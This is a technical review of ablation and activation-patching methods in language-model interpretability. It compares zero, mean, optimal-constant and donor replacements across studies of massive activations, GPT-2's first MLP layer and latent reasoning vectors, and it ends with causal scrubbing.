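Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the zero and mean replacements on many more models. They added the usual start-of-text token, which the original experiments left out. These are some of their perplexities on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
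| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4-14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |

Setting the massive activations to their mean was harmless in all of these models, but setting them to zero had effects ranging from collapse to almost nothing. A value can therefore be very large and constant without being important. Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models zeroing would damage.

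Several newer models have no massive activations. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, found them in Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3 but not in GPT-OSS, which has learned parameters that act as a sink. In Qwen3-Next, where a gate can reduce a head's output directly, the largest activation was only 38.5.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues found further evidence for this by training 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different designs. An extra normalisation step reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 and slightly improved perplexity, from 10.1 to 9.8, while attention sinks remained about as common. Giving each attention head a gate that depends on the current activations nearly eliminated both the large activations and the sinks, with perplexity unchanged at 10.1. The collapse after zeroing therefore shows that a trained network has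 come to depend on these values, not that predicting text requires them.

Suppressing massive activations without providing a substitute can make training fail, as it did when Qiu and colleagues capped activations at 100 in a 2-billion-parameter model. With gates in the attention layers, even a cap of 10 raised the final loss by only 0.003. They argue that the large values serve to rescale everything else through normalisation, and that gates can do this instead. Sun, Canziani and colleagues replaced normalisation with a function that acts on each entry separately and saw no loss of performance, but Qiu and colleagues saw a large loss when they made the same kind of replacement.

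### The constant that does the least damage

The mean works well for massive activations because they are nearly constant. When a component's output varies more, the mean may differ from the least damaging constant, which Li and Janson use instead. They call this optimal ablation. Let M(x) be the model's prediction on prompt x, and M_A(x, a) its prediction when component A outputs a instead of its own value. The best constant and the remaining loss gap are

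a* = argmin_a E_x[ L(M_A(x, a), M(x)) ]

Δ_opt = E_x[ L(M_A(x, a*), M(x)) ]

where E_x is the average over the prompts of a task. L is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same.

Δ_opt, the gap for the constant a*, cannot exceed the gap for zero or mean ablation, because zero and the mean are constants and a* has the lowest loss of all constants. It cannot exceed the expected gap for random donors either. A random donor supplies a different value each time, but the choice doesn't depend on the prompt, so the expected gap is an average of the gaps for various constants, each of which is at least Δ_opt. The proof doesn't cover donors matched to the prompt, such as the same sentence with other names, because they preserve some information about the prompt.

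We usually can't calculate a* exactly, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, prescribes the same starting point and up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if the loss on held-out examples no longer falls. If the search gets stuck before reaching a*, the estimated gap will be too large.

Removing information can increase a model's loss far less than inserting a misleading value. Suppose a model has two possible prompts, relies entirely on A to tell them apart, and is always certain of the right answer. Without A's information, it should give each answer a probability of one half, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If we instead insert A's value from the other prompt, the model becomes certain of the wrong answer and the loss is infinite.

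When Li and Janson compared replacements in GPT-2 small, they zeroed a component's output everywhere except at the first token position, because the output there is the same on every prompt and heads may use it as a default. The excess damage from zeros in that experiment therefore did not come from zeroing outputs at the first-token attention sink.

### Circuits and factual recall with better constants

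The choice of replacement matters more when researchers ablate many components together, as they do when they test a circuit by ablating everything outside it. A circuit is a small set of connections that is supposed to be enough for a task. Li and Janson searched GPT-2 small for the best 1,000-connection circuits for indirect object identification. When they used optimal constants outside the circuit, the loss gap was 62% lower than with means, 88% lower than with random donors and 32% lower than with matched donors.

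Optimal constants also made circuits that earlier researchers had worked out by hand look better. Under the other replacement methods, the search found circuits that had fewer connections than the hand-built one and a gap 84 to 85% lower. With optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size had a gap only 29% lower. On a second task, completing a date range with a later year, the corresponding figures were 70 to 84% and 42%. Li and Janson conclude that the hand-built circuits were roughly right and that poor replacements had inflated their measured losses. Another possibility is that the fitted constants themselves improve the circuits' performance. A constant can't carry information about which prompt the model has received, but it can supply what all the prompts of a task have in common, such as that the next word should be a name.

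They also repeated causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, replacing the subject's embeddings with a fitted constant instead of adding noise. On held-out facts, the probability of the right answer was 30.6% in the clean run, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant. With the constant, restoring the outputs of attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, whereas the best five-layer window with noise recovered 20.2%. Around layers 15 to 23, average recovery was 7.0% with noise and 1.7% with the constant. Recovery therefore differed more between layers with the constant, and some attention layers recovered over 8% on their own.

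The high scores need some caution, because Li and Janson fitted the constant so that restoring the tested component would work as well as possible. The low scores are more convincing, since the fitting should have raised them too.

### What a constant cannot settle

If the output depends linearly on a component and the loss is squared error, the mean is the best constant to replace the component with. Otherwise it can be a very poor one. Suppose a component's output h is 4 on half of the prompts and −4 on the rest, and later layers use only its size, giving a margin of 2 − | |h| − 4 |. Replacing h with its mean, 0, lowers the margin from 2 to −2. Yet only the sign of h differs between prompts, and the answer doesn't depend on it, so a constant of either 4 or −4 does no damage. The same happens when the values lie on a ring and later layers use only their distance from the centre. Damage from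 mean ablation therefore doesn't prove that the model uses the component's content.

Optimal ablation corrects this error but can leave some misleading information in place. If every possible value pushes later layers toward a particular answer, no constant is neutral. The gap then includes the effect of pushing the model toward the wrong answer on some prompts.

A gap near zero is also ambiguous, because the model may use the component but have a backup for it. Suppose two components both carry the answer, and later layers read the second only when the first is zero. The model normally relies on the first, so replacing its value with the opposite one would reverse the answer. But setting it to zero does no harm, so a search for the least harmful constant will find zero, leaving no gap. Li and Janson take a gap near zero as support for the hypothesis that the component provides no relevant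 information for the task, though they acknowledge that their method may bring unused mechanisms into play. They think a model is unlikely to have many such mechanisms, because redundancy wastes capacity, but they did not test this.

The result also depends on the set of prompts. A component that signals "the answer is a city" has the same output on every question about cities, so a constant can replace it on those questions without hurting performance. Adding questions about people and dates would reveal its role. The finding about massive activations is stronger in this respect, because setting them to their averages worked on encyclopedia articles, web pages and books.

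A large gap doesn't show which property of the prompt the model needed. Li and Janson suggest fitting k constants and using, for each prompt, the one that gives the lowest loss. If a few constants are enough, the component may only be sorting prompts into a few classes. But this method uses the right answer to choose the constant, so the choice itself can give the model information that the component never carried.

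## GPT-2's first MLP layer: swapping an output against deleting it

GPT-2 small completes "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with "Yahoo". Guo and colleagues replaced the output of the model's first MLP layer (MLP0) at the last word of this prompt with the same layer's output on "Cologne Carnival can be found in". "Yahoo" fell from first to 95th among the predicted tokens. Yet standard methods rank MLP0 only 9th to 13th among the model's 12 attention layers and 12 MLP layers.

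Their explanation is that the standard methods mostly measure what happens when a component's output is missing, while MLP0 matters more when its output is wrong. To test this, they swap in a component's output from another prompt and compare the effect with setting that component's output to zero.

### Two scores and their difference

The procedure for factual recall has five steps:

1. Run the model on 500 prompts and record the margin Y (the logit difference) for each.
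2. For each prompt A, find the ten prompts most similar to it and pick one of them as the donor B.
3. Run A again with one layer's output at the last token replaced by that layer's output on B, and record the new margin, Y_swap.
4. Run A again with the same output set to zero, and record Y_zero.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for all 24 layers and 500 pairs.

Two prompts count as similar if their margins are similar and each layer directly adds about the same amount to the answer's logit in both. Guo and colleagues first put all these features on a common scale so that none dominates the search. They aim to find donors that suit the receiving run but still differ in content.

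The two scores and their difference are

S_swap = average of (Y − Y_swap)² / (2 Var(Y))

S_zero = average of (Y − Y_zero)² / (2 Var(Y))

δ = S_swap − S_zero

where Var(Y) is the variance of the clean margin across prompts. The squared difference between two independently drawn margins averages 2 Var(Y), so a score of 1 means that the intervention changed the margin as much as switching to a random prompt would. The scores are adapted from Sobol indices, which statisticians use to divide the variance of an output among its inputs.

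If δ is positive, wrong content does more harm than no content, and Guo and colleagues call the component a content channel for that task. If δ is negative, they call it a substrate.

A bootstrap estimates the uncertainty in the scores. Each draw takes 500 pairs at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, and the scores are recalculated. The middle 95% of the results from 1,000 draws gives a 95% confidence interval. The three margins of a pair stay together, so an unusual prompt affects both scores in the same draw.

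They also discard any layer for which either score exceeds 1. In the ideal case, where components vary independently and a swap is a perfect resample, the swap score cannot exceed 1, so a higher value suggests that the intervention has taken the model off-distribution. Across three tasks in GPT-2 small, this rule excluded 3 of 72 results, all from the first layer. Two of the three came from a task in which the model must continue a repeated sequence. In one example from that task, swapping MLP0's output lowered the rank of the right token, "refining", from first to 3,408th.

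The threshold catches only severe disruption, so it can miss a swap that disrupts the model but scores well below 1. It can also exclude genuine findings when applied to the zero score. If a model depends heavily on a constant, as some do on their massive activations, deleting that constant may well give a score above 1, which would remove the clearest examples of a substrate from the analysis.

### What the sign of δ means

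Guo and colleagues justify the reading of δ with their Proposition 4. It divides a component's output into a fixed part, the same on every prompt, and a part that varies with the prompt. The content mass C is the average squared effect of the varying part on the margin, and the substrate mass N is the same quantity for the fixed part.

A swap leaves the fixed part alone because donors, like means, delete only the information that varies across the chosen prompts, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out. The swap removes A's varying part and inserts B's. If the two are independent, their variances add, and the average squared change is 2C. Zeroing removes the varying part and the fixed part, and inserts nothing, for a change of C + N. Dividing by 2 Var(Y) gives

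S_swap ≈ C / Var(Y)

S_zero ≈ (C + N) / (2 Var(Y))

δ ≈ (C − N) / (2 Var(Y))

The sign of δ therefore shows which of the two masses is larger, provided the gap between them exceeds the approximation errors. Those errors come from curvature in the model's response and from parts of the output that fit neither category. Nobody can measure them directly in a real model, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. They checked the theorem on simulated data, but every simulation had more content than substrate, so they never tested a negative sign.

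The toy components P, Q and R show what the statistic can detect. P always outputs 5, Q outputs +1 or −1 depending on which answer is right, and R outputs both numbers. The clean margin is always 2, so we can't divide by its variance, which is zero. The table instead gives average squared changes, with donors that have the same answer half the time.

| Component | Swap | Zero | Swap minus zero | Mean | Swap minus mean |
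|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, always 5 | 0 | 25 | −25 | 0 | 0 |
| Q, +1 or −1 | 8 | 4 | +4 | 4 | +4 |
| R, both | 8 | 49 | −41 | 4 | +4 |

For Q, the squared changes are 0 with a same-answer donor and 16 with an other-answer donor, which average to 8.

The statistic classifies P and Q correctly. R gets a strongly negative score, even though a donor with the other answer reverses the model's choice, as it does for Q. A negative δ therefore shows only that deleting a component does more harm than giving it the wrong content, and the model may still use that content. Subtracting the effect of the mean is a better test for content in this example, because the mean leaves R's constant in place.

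The result also depends on how often donors share the content under test. If three-quarters of Q's donors had the same answer as the receiving prompt, Q's swap score would fall to 4 and δ to zero, though Q itself had not changed. Choosing donors for similarity creates this risk. In the real data, matched donors shared a relation with the receiving prompt slightly too often. When Guo and colleagues reweighted the pairs to correct for this, MLP0's swap score rose from 0.181 to 0.197.

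### The scores in factual recall

MLP0 has the highest swap score of the 24 layers, 0.181, followed by the attention layer in layer 9 with 0.044. MLP0's swap score is 2.31 times its zero score, and its δ is 0.103. The last MLP layer has the lowest δ, −0.007.

The standard methods rank MLP0 much lower. Zero ablation puts it 9th. Direct logit attribution, which measures how much a component's output adds directly to the answer's score, puts it 11th. AtP*, a fast, gradient-based approximation to patching, puts it 13th.

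Some of this disagreement may come from the scoring rather than the choice between swapping and deleting. In the paper's pruning experiment, the zero-ablation ranking uses the average fall in the margin, so a rise on one prompt cancels a fall on another. The swap score squares the changes, so they can't cancel. When Guo and colleagues scored mean ablation with squared changes, MLP0 also ranked first. Deletion can therefore detect this layer's importance if the score counts changes in both directions.

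The mean-ablation test was meant to check that the result did not depend on using zero as the replacement value. On a repeat run, MLP0 scored 0.170 for swapping and 0.103 for mean ablation, a difference of +0.067. Guo and colleagues take the positive sign to confirm that MLP0 is a content channel. But by the reasoning of their theorem, replacing the output with its mean should give C / (2 Var(Y)), half the swap score, so the difference should be positive for any component that has content, including one like R that is mainly a substrate. The test therefore supports the claim that MLP0 carries content the model responds to, but it can't show that the content outweighs the substrate.

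The figures also don't quite fit the theorem. Zeroing should do at least as much damage as substituting the mean, because it also removes the fixed part, but in the repeat run zeroing scored only 0.078, against 0.103 for the mean. The swap score should be at most twice the zero score, and exactly twice when there is no substrate. The observed ratio of 2.31 might exceed 2 by chance, but the ratio for the first MLP layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the other model in the study, is 5.37.

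This could be because the proof assumes that the varying part of the output has no average effect on the margin. But a component whose content helps the model answer correctly will raise the margin on average, as Q does on every prompt. Suppose that removing the content lowers the margin by 2 and removing the fixed part raises it by 1. Zeroing the output then lowers the margin by only 1, so the squared change is 1, compared with 4 for replacing it with the mean and 8 for swapping. Zero ablation would understate the component's importance because the two effects partly cancel. A large positive δ could then reflect this cancellation as well as the amount of content.

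### Subject, relation or last word

A swap changes everything that differs between two prompts. To find out which difference matters, Guo and colleagues used facts made up of a subject, such as Yahoo! Tech, and a relation, such as being owned by someone. They took 47 subjects that each appear with at least three relations and formed three sets of 141 pairs: those with nothing in common, those with the same relation, and those with the same subject.

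For MLP0, the swap score was 0.214 when both the subject and the relation differed, 0.172 when only the relation differed, and 0.081 when only the subject differed. Keeping the relation the same removed more than half of the effect. For the attention layer in block 9, keeping the subject the same reduced the score from 0.067 to 0.014, while keeping the relation the same made little difference. Guo and colleagues conclude that MLP0 carries the relation and that the later attention layer retrieves information about the subject. When they scored the heads in layers 9 to 11 separately, head 8 of layer 9 scored highest. They identify it as a fact-retrieval head known from earlier research.

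This is stronger evidence than δ that the model relies on content, because all the replacements come from real prompts and the damage depends on what the donor shares with the receiving run. General fragility would not easily produce opposite patterns in two layers.

The same-subject pairs were less closely matched than the same-relation pairs, with a median gap between margins 1.63 times as large. Guo and colleagues argue that this makes their finding about the relation conservative. That is true for layer 9, where the same-subject pairs scored low despite the looser matching. But for MLP0 they scored high, and the looser matching could have contributed. The bias is probably small, since changing the closeness of the donors had little effect on MLP0's score in a separate test.

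A simpler account of MLP0 is that it carries the last word of the prompt. The swap takes place at that word, and prompts about the same relation often end in the same word. Prompts about ownership, for example, may end in "by". In GPT-2 small, the first MLP's output largely takes over the role of the word's original embedding. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that subtracting the embedding from the residual stream just after MLP0 slightly reduced the model's average loss, from 3.047 to 3.044. Swapping MLP0's output at the end of the Yahoo prompt may therefore be much like changing its last word from "by" to "in".

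On this account, the model still relies on the content the component carries, but that content is a word rather than an abstract relation. This would also explain why, as Zhang and Nanda noted, GPT-2's first MLP strongly affects the output on any task. Testing the account would require pairs that share a relation but end in different words, and pairs that share the last word but not the relation.

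The effect also varies greatly between relations. Ownership, the relation in the Yahoo example, has a swap score of 0.93, about five times the score for all prompts together. Occupation scores 0.57 and musical or literary genre 0.35, but half of the 22 relations with enough prompts score 0.10 or less.

### Whether the swap itself does damage

A donor activation can fit badly with the run that receives it. Grant and colleagues illustrated this mixing problem with a disc, and they prove that it arises unless the natural states form a box aligned with the axes. A large swap score could therefore partly measure the mismatch, which Li and Janson count as spoofing.

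Closer donors can greatly reduce the problem. On indirect object identification, Li and Janson's best constant did 17.7% as much damage as a random donor for the median component, but 88.9% as much as a donor that kept the sentence and changed the names, so the closer donors avoided most of the excess damage. Those donors shared nearly all their words with the receiving prompt. Guo and colleagues instead match prompts by margin and by the size of each layer's contribution, and the Yahoo and Cologne prompts share very little wording.

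Guo and colleagues tested their donor matching in a small artificial network whose second part works properly only when its inputs fit together. The swap score there was about 0.01 with close donors and rose above 1 with random ones. In GPT-2 small, they chose donors from the nearest 1, 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 neighbours, and at random. MLP0's score stayed between 0.124 and 0.189 with no clear trend, and random donors gave 0.167.

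This stability shows that the high score doesn't depend on one particular way of choosing donors. It doesn't rule out disruption, though. Matching had no measurable effect in the real model, so either the swaps were not disruptive to begin with, or matching on these features doesn't make them less disruptive.

They also compared matched donors with three other sources of replacement activations:

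| Source of the replacement | MLP0 | Attention in layer 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched factual prompt | 0.181 | 0.044 |
| Random factual prompt | 0.202 | 0.048 |
| Indirect object identification prompt | 0.196 | 0.083 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.101 | 0.033 |

Noise carries no fact, but it still produced 56% of the matched score for MLP0 and 75% for layer 9. Much of this damage may come from losing the original content, since mean ablation gave similar scores of 0.103 and 0.027. The extra damage from real donors would then come from the wrong content they bring in. This comparison is fair only if the noise is about as far from the original activation as the donors are.

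In layer 9, swapping in an output from the other task did nearly twice as much damage as swapping in a matched one. The other task's prompts are about people's names, and layer 9 helps copy names to the output in that task. The model may have used the inserted names as content, or the foreign activation may simply have been a poor fit for the new prompt.

The scores can't distinguish these possibilities, because squaring a change discards its direction, and the margin tracks only two answers fixed in advance. If MLP0 carries the relation, swapping in "can be found in" should make the model name the place where Yahoo! Tech is, but a general collapse could produce the same score. Matched swaps of MLP0 reversed the model's preference between the two answers in 13.2% of pairs, and noise did so in 10.6%. A fuller test would check whether the answer changes to the one expected from the donor, and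 whether it stays the same when the donor has the same value, as researchers have done for latent reasoning vectors.

Another experiment followed the effect of the swap through the network. Guo and colleagues swapped MLP0's output but held the outputs of the late layers at the values from the clean run. This is known as clamping. They then calculated

recovered share = 1 − (average squared change with clamping) / (average squared change without it)

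Clamping the late attention and MLP layers together recovered 0.82 of the change (95% interval 0.77 to 0.86). Of this, 0.57 came from the late MLPs alone, 0.17 from late attention alone, and 0.08 was shared. The swapped vector therefore acts mainly by changing what later layers compute, and only a little by passing directly through the residual stream to the output. But clamping supplies late outputs from a healthy run, so it would also repair the damage if the swap had merely disrupted those layers.

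### Other tasks, pruning and larger models

The roles reverse on indirect object identification, where MLP0 has a δ of −0.122 and the attention blocks in layers 9 and 10 have δs of +0.446 and +0.237, respectively. Guo and colleagues conclude that a component's role depends on the task and donors as well as the component itself.

The choice of donors alone may explain MLP0's change of sign. Prompts in this task typically end in "to", as in "John gave a book to". If MLP0 mainly carries the last word, nearly every donor supplies the same content, and the swap changes little. The model could still be relying on that word, but these donors would not reveal it, as with the same-answer donors for Q.

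In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the first attention layer has the highest swap score for factual recall, and Guo and colleagues treat it as the counterpart of GPT-2's MLP0. But its δ is strongly negative, meaning that deleting its output has an even larger effect than swapping in another prompt's activations, as with R. Calling the layer a substrate would hide how strongly it responds to swaps, and calling it the same kind of content channel as GPT-2's MLP0 would hide its stronger response to deletion.

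The pruning experiment tests whether the swap score identifies layers that are useful on their own. Guo and colleagues kept the top few layers of GPT-2 small, zeroed the others at the last token, and measured how often the model still gave the right answer and how much of the clean logit difference remained. The intact model was right on 91.2% of the prompts.

| Layers kept | Accuracy, swap ranking | Accuracy, zero ranking | Logit difference kept, swap ranking | Logit difference kept, zero ranking |
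|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70.0% | 57.4% | 78.5% | 26.4% |
| 4 | 75.4% | 78.0% | 50.2% | 44.9% |
| 8 | 81.6% | 81.4% | 76.4% | 63.6% |

With two layers, the swap ranking keeps MLP0 and the attention in layer 9, and it beats the zero ranking by 12.6 percentage points (95% interval 6.6 to 18.6). With four layers, the zero ranking is slightly more accurate. With eight, the two are almost equally accurate, though the swap ranking retains more of the logit difference. The experiment ranks layers by the swap score alone, so it doesn't test whether the sign of δ separates content from substrate.

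Guo and colleagues also infer that keeping only eight layers would remove 54.3 million parameters, or 43.6% of the model, at the same accuracy. Their experiment doesn't support this, because it zeroed outputs only at the last token. All 24 layers still ran at earlier tokens, and the attention layers kept at the last token could use the results, whereas deleting the parameters would remove the other 16 layers at every token.

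All these results come from two small models, with 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and from one-token answers. Guo and colleagues describe an extension to longer answers that sums the logit differences over the answer's tokens, but they have not tried it. They also intervene only at the last token, so their results don't contradict noise-based tracing, which locates facts at the last token of the subject.

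Wrong content can also do more harm than missing content in a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) replaced the activations of the 0.1% of neurons most important for one formal reasoning task. Accuracy on other formal reasoning tasks fell by 32.9 percentage points when the replacements came from an altered version of the problem, 8.0 when they were mean activations and 6.2 when they were zeros. The comparison favours a larger drop for the first kind of replacement, because the researchers selected the neurons by estimating the effect of that kind of replacement.

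## Latent reasoning vectors: donors with the same value, another value or noise

The swap scores for GPT-2 did not show which answer a swap moved the model towards. Researchers have checked this in models that do arithmetic in hidden vectors. If a model uses a vector that carries the intermediate result 16, replacing it with one that carries 20 should produce the wrong answer that follows from 20.

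### Reasoning without words

Language models usually solve multi-step problems by writing out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. At each position, the model converts its final-layer vector into a token, and the embedding of that token becomes the next input. A latent reasoning model skips the conversion and feeds the vector straight back in, so it produces no readable text until the answer.

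Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, describe two designs that researchers often study, Coconut and CODI. They run in nearly the same way:

1. The model reads the question, followed by a marker that opens the latent phase.
2. It takes the final-layer vector at that position as its next input.
3. It repeats this for a fixed number of steps, often six.
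4. A second marker closes the latent phase, and the model writes its answer in ordinary tokens.

CODI also passes each vector through a small two-layer network before feeding it back, but the main difference is in training. Coconut starts from a model that writes out its reasoning and replaces the written steps with latent vectors in stages. CODI trains one model to answer both with written reasoning and with latent vectors. When the model uses latent vectors, CODI trains its internal state just before the answer to be closer to its state at the same point with written reasoning. Neither method specifies what an individual vector should contain, so researchers have to find out by experiment.

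### Why a changed answer is weak evidence

The simplest experiment is to set one latent vector to zero. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this to one vector at a time in Coconut and CODI models and counted how often the final answer changed. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, several models changed 10 to 20% of their answers or more. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the figure mostly stayed below 10%. Li and colleagues treat these rates as measuring how necessary each step is, and suggest that arithmetic relies more on the latent computation.

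Disruption could produce the same results. The model does not normally feed a vector of zeros back into itself, and because each vector depends on the earlier ones, zeroing the third also changes the fourth, fifth and sixth. The tests also differ in sensitivity. A small disturbance can turn 24 into 25, which counts as a changed answer, but it may not change which option the model ranks first when it chooses from a fixed few.

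An experiment on image models shows how misleading zeros can be. Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, studied four models that answer questions about pictures and produce latent vectors meant to represent helpful intermediate images. These are the results for one of them, Monet, after its first stage of training:

| Latent vectors supplied | Accuracy |
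|---|---|
| The model's own | 76% |
| Made from part of an unrelated image | 75% |
| Gaussian noise | 71% |
| Zeros | 41% |
| None, with the latent phase skipped | 78% |

Replacing the vectors with zeros lowers the model's score by 35 points, but removing them entirely raises it slightly. The model therefore didn't need anything in the vectors, and the 35-point drop measures the harm done by the zeros. After a further stage of training, the same model scored 85% with zeros and 83% with its own vectors, so the zeros no longer lowered its score.

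### Intermediate results in the third and fifth vectors

In December 2025, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues, in *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, published an experiment with better controls. They trained a CODI model with six latent steps, based on Llama 3.2 1B, and tested it on word problems like this one: a team starts with 3 members and recruits 5 more, and then each member recruits 2 people. The solution takes three steps:

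3 + 5 = 8

8 × 2 = 16

8 + 16 = 24

They wrote 20 such templates and filled them with numbers from 1 to 10, which gave 1,000 prompts for most of the experiments.

To see what the vectors might contain, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to an internal vector and shows which tokens score highest. The first intermediate result, here 8, appeared strongly at the third latent vector, and the second, here 16, at the fifth. The final answer did not appear. They attribute this to the written solutions used in training, which left out the last step.

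Dilgren and Wiegreffe found similar content in Coconut and CODI. They changed one number in a question and checked whether the number they decoded from a vector changed as the arithmetic requires. For a Coconut model based on GPT-2 small, they could verify a complete chain of steps in 93% of correctly answered problems if one of three such changes per step had to succeed, and in 67% if all three did. This shows that the vectors carry intermediate results, but not that the model uses them to produce the answer. In the CODI model, the intermediate results were just as easy to read on many problems it got wrong.

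Cywinski and colleagues therefore overwrote one vector at a time with one of three replacements:

- the average vector from other prompts with the same intermediate value
- the average vector from other prompts with different intermediate values
- a random vector

At the third and fifth positions, the same-value average left accuracy unchanged, while the other-value average clearly reduced it. Neither average had an effect at the remaining positions. Random vectors did not reduce accuracy at the last two positions.

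Cywinski and colleagues suggest that the vectors at the remaining positions may represent something general about doing maths problems. If so, they would resemble the toy component P, which always outputs 5, and a test using only the random vector could not have distinguished them from the third and fifth vectors.

The same-value average is a strong control because it comes from different prompts. Averaging keeps the intermediate value and whatever else all the prompts share, but blurs the original vector's other information. Accuracy did not fall, so the model apparently did not need that other information on these problems.

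The other-value result is less decisive. An average over several different values may not represent any one of them, so it could act like mean ablation, removing the 16 without supplying another number. It is also probably further from the original vector than the same-value average, because it differs in the value as well as in everything else. That distance alone could explain some of the lost accuracy.

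### The predicted wrong answer

Cywinski and colleagues dealt with this by computing a separate average for each value of the second intermediate result. They put these averages into the fifth vector and checked whether the model gave the answer that follows from the new value.

Suppose we replace the vector for 16 with one for 20. The last step should then be 8 + 20 = 28. One prompt that could contribute to the average for 20 describes a team that starts with 4 members, recruits 6 and then has each member recruit 2. The answer to that prompt is 10 + 20 = 30. Since 28 isn't the answer to either problem, the model can reach it by adding the donor's 20 to its own 8, but not by copying the donor's answer.

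Without a patch, the model almost never gave the predicted answer. It gave that answer much more often after an average vector was patched in, whether the average came from prompts with the same template or different ones. The same was true when the patch also included the residual stream at every layer of the fifth position. Random vectors produced the predicted answer far less often than any of these patches.

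The predicted answer still didn't appear very often. Cywinski and colleagues attribute this to how little they had changed. The question still contained the original numbers, and the model can partly work out the results from those.

Even a modest rate of matches can be strong evidence that the model uses the vector, because disruption would rarely produce the exact number predicted. Suppose a patch reduces the number of right answers from 110 to 80 out of 200. Either reliance on the vector or disruption could explain that drop. But if disruption scatters the new mistakes over many numbers, perhaps 2 of the 200 answers will match the prediction by accident. Disruption alone would then be very unlikely to produce 20 matches (the chance is below one in a trillion if the answers were independent), even though the other 180 answers did not follow the patch.

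The random vector gives an imperfect estimate of how often answers match by accident. It may differ from a real latent vector in length as well as content, and it may cause different kinds of mistakes than an ordinary donor does. Researchers could get a closer estimate by scoring each answer from the patched runs against the prediction for a different donor value. If the runs patched with 20 gave the answer for 12 as often as the answer for 20, the patch would not be controlling the result.

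Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, report much higher rates in a small CODI model with three layers. It received three numbers and had to compute

s₂ = x₁x₂ + 1 (mod 50)

s₃ = s₂x₃ + 1 (mod 50)

where "mod 50" means the remainder after division by 50. With inputs 3, 5 and 2, the intermediate value is 16 and the answer is 33. A donor with inputs 4, 5 and 2 has the intermediate value 21 and the answer 43. Its last input is the same, so replacing 16 with 21 should change the answer to 43.

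Swaps of this kind changed the output to the donor's answer in 90.1% of cases at the marker that opens the latent phase, 80.1% at the first latent vector and 71.5% at the second. At the fifth, the rate was 0.5%.

Here the predicted answer is also the donor's own answer, so the swap alone can't rule out that the vectors carry the finished result. Other experiments make this unlikely. The last input could not be decoded from the latent vectors, and when Liang and Pan corrupted that input, restoring clean latent vectors recovered none of the lost accuracy. The model appears to take the last number directly from the question.

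Less of the working can be decoded when the calculation is longer. When the task had four or more steps, Liang and Pan could reliably decode only the last one or two intermediate values. In an earlier version of their paper, Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a complete solution in the vectors of a CODI model for 85% of the two-step problems it answered correctly, but for only 20% of the five-step ones. A predicted-answer test requires knowing which value a vector carries and what the model does with it next, so it is easiest on short problems with a fixed structure.

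Researchers can use donors in the same way on ordinary models. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, gave five language models prompts that redefine a word, such as "small means big", and then ask for a synonym of that word. The usual meaning of "small" reduces the model's preference for the answer "big". Patching three positions with activations from a prompt that defines a neutral word instead of "small" restored 92 to 106% of the lost preference. Recovery fell in all 142 cases when the activation for one of those positions, the word "big" in the definition, came from a different item.

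This control lacks a same-value donor. The other items usually define their word as something else, so the donor brings in the wrong target word and may also fit badly with the other two patches. Wang notes that donors with the same target would be needed to tell whether the activation carries just the word or also its link to the word being defined. The scores also cover only two answers, so they don't show whether the model moved towards the donor's word.

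### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced causal scrubbing, a general form of the same-value test. It tests a hypothesis about a whole computation by replacing every activation with another that the hypothesis treats as equivalent.

For the team problem, the hypothesis could be that the third vector carries only the first result, the fifth carries only the second, and the answer is their sum. The test would then work as follows:

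1. Replace the third vector with one from a random prompt whose first result is also 8, such as a prompt that adds 2 and 6.
2. Replace the fifth vector with one from another random prompt whose second result is also 16.
3. Replace everything the hypothesis calls irrelevant with activations from unrelated prompts.
4. Apply the same rule to the earlier computations that feed into each of these.
5. Compare the model's average performance with its performance before the replacements.

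If the hypothesis is right, performance should stay about the same. If the model also uses the fact that the 8 came from 3 and 5, performance should fall, because the replacements will destroy that information. Using individual donors is a harsher intervention than using averages, as in the CODI experiment, because each donor brings in specific wrong details that an average would blur.

Passing the test doesn't show that every part of the hypothesis is needed. If the model never reads a vector, any replacement leaves performance unchanged, including one with the same value. A hypothesis that is too detailed can also pass. Suppose the hypothesis is that the third vector carries the result and the wording of the question, but the model uses only the result. Donors must then match the original on both, so the replacement changes the vector even less. In the extreme case, a hypothesis that treats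 every detail as relevant allows only the original activation as a donor and always passes. Researchers therefore also need donors with a different value.

### Whether the vectors are enough, and whether the model needs them

Cywinski and colleagues also tested whether the intermediate values alone are enough to reach the right answer. They replaced the activations on each question with averages over 50 versions of its template, each with different numbers. This kept the structure of the problem but blurred the numbers, and the model almost never answered correctly. They then put latent vectors back in.

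With the original vectors, accuracy rose to about 20%, compared with 55% in normal runs. Vectors averaged over other prompts with the same intermediate values did equally well, while averages from prompts with different values recovered no accuracy. The recovery therefore depends on the values, and the other details in the original vectors added no benefit.

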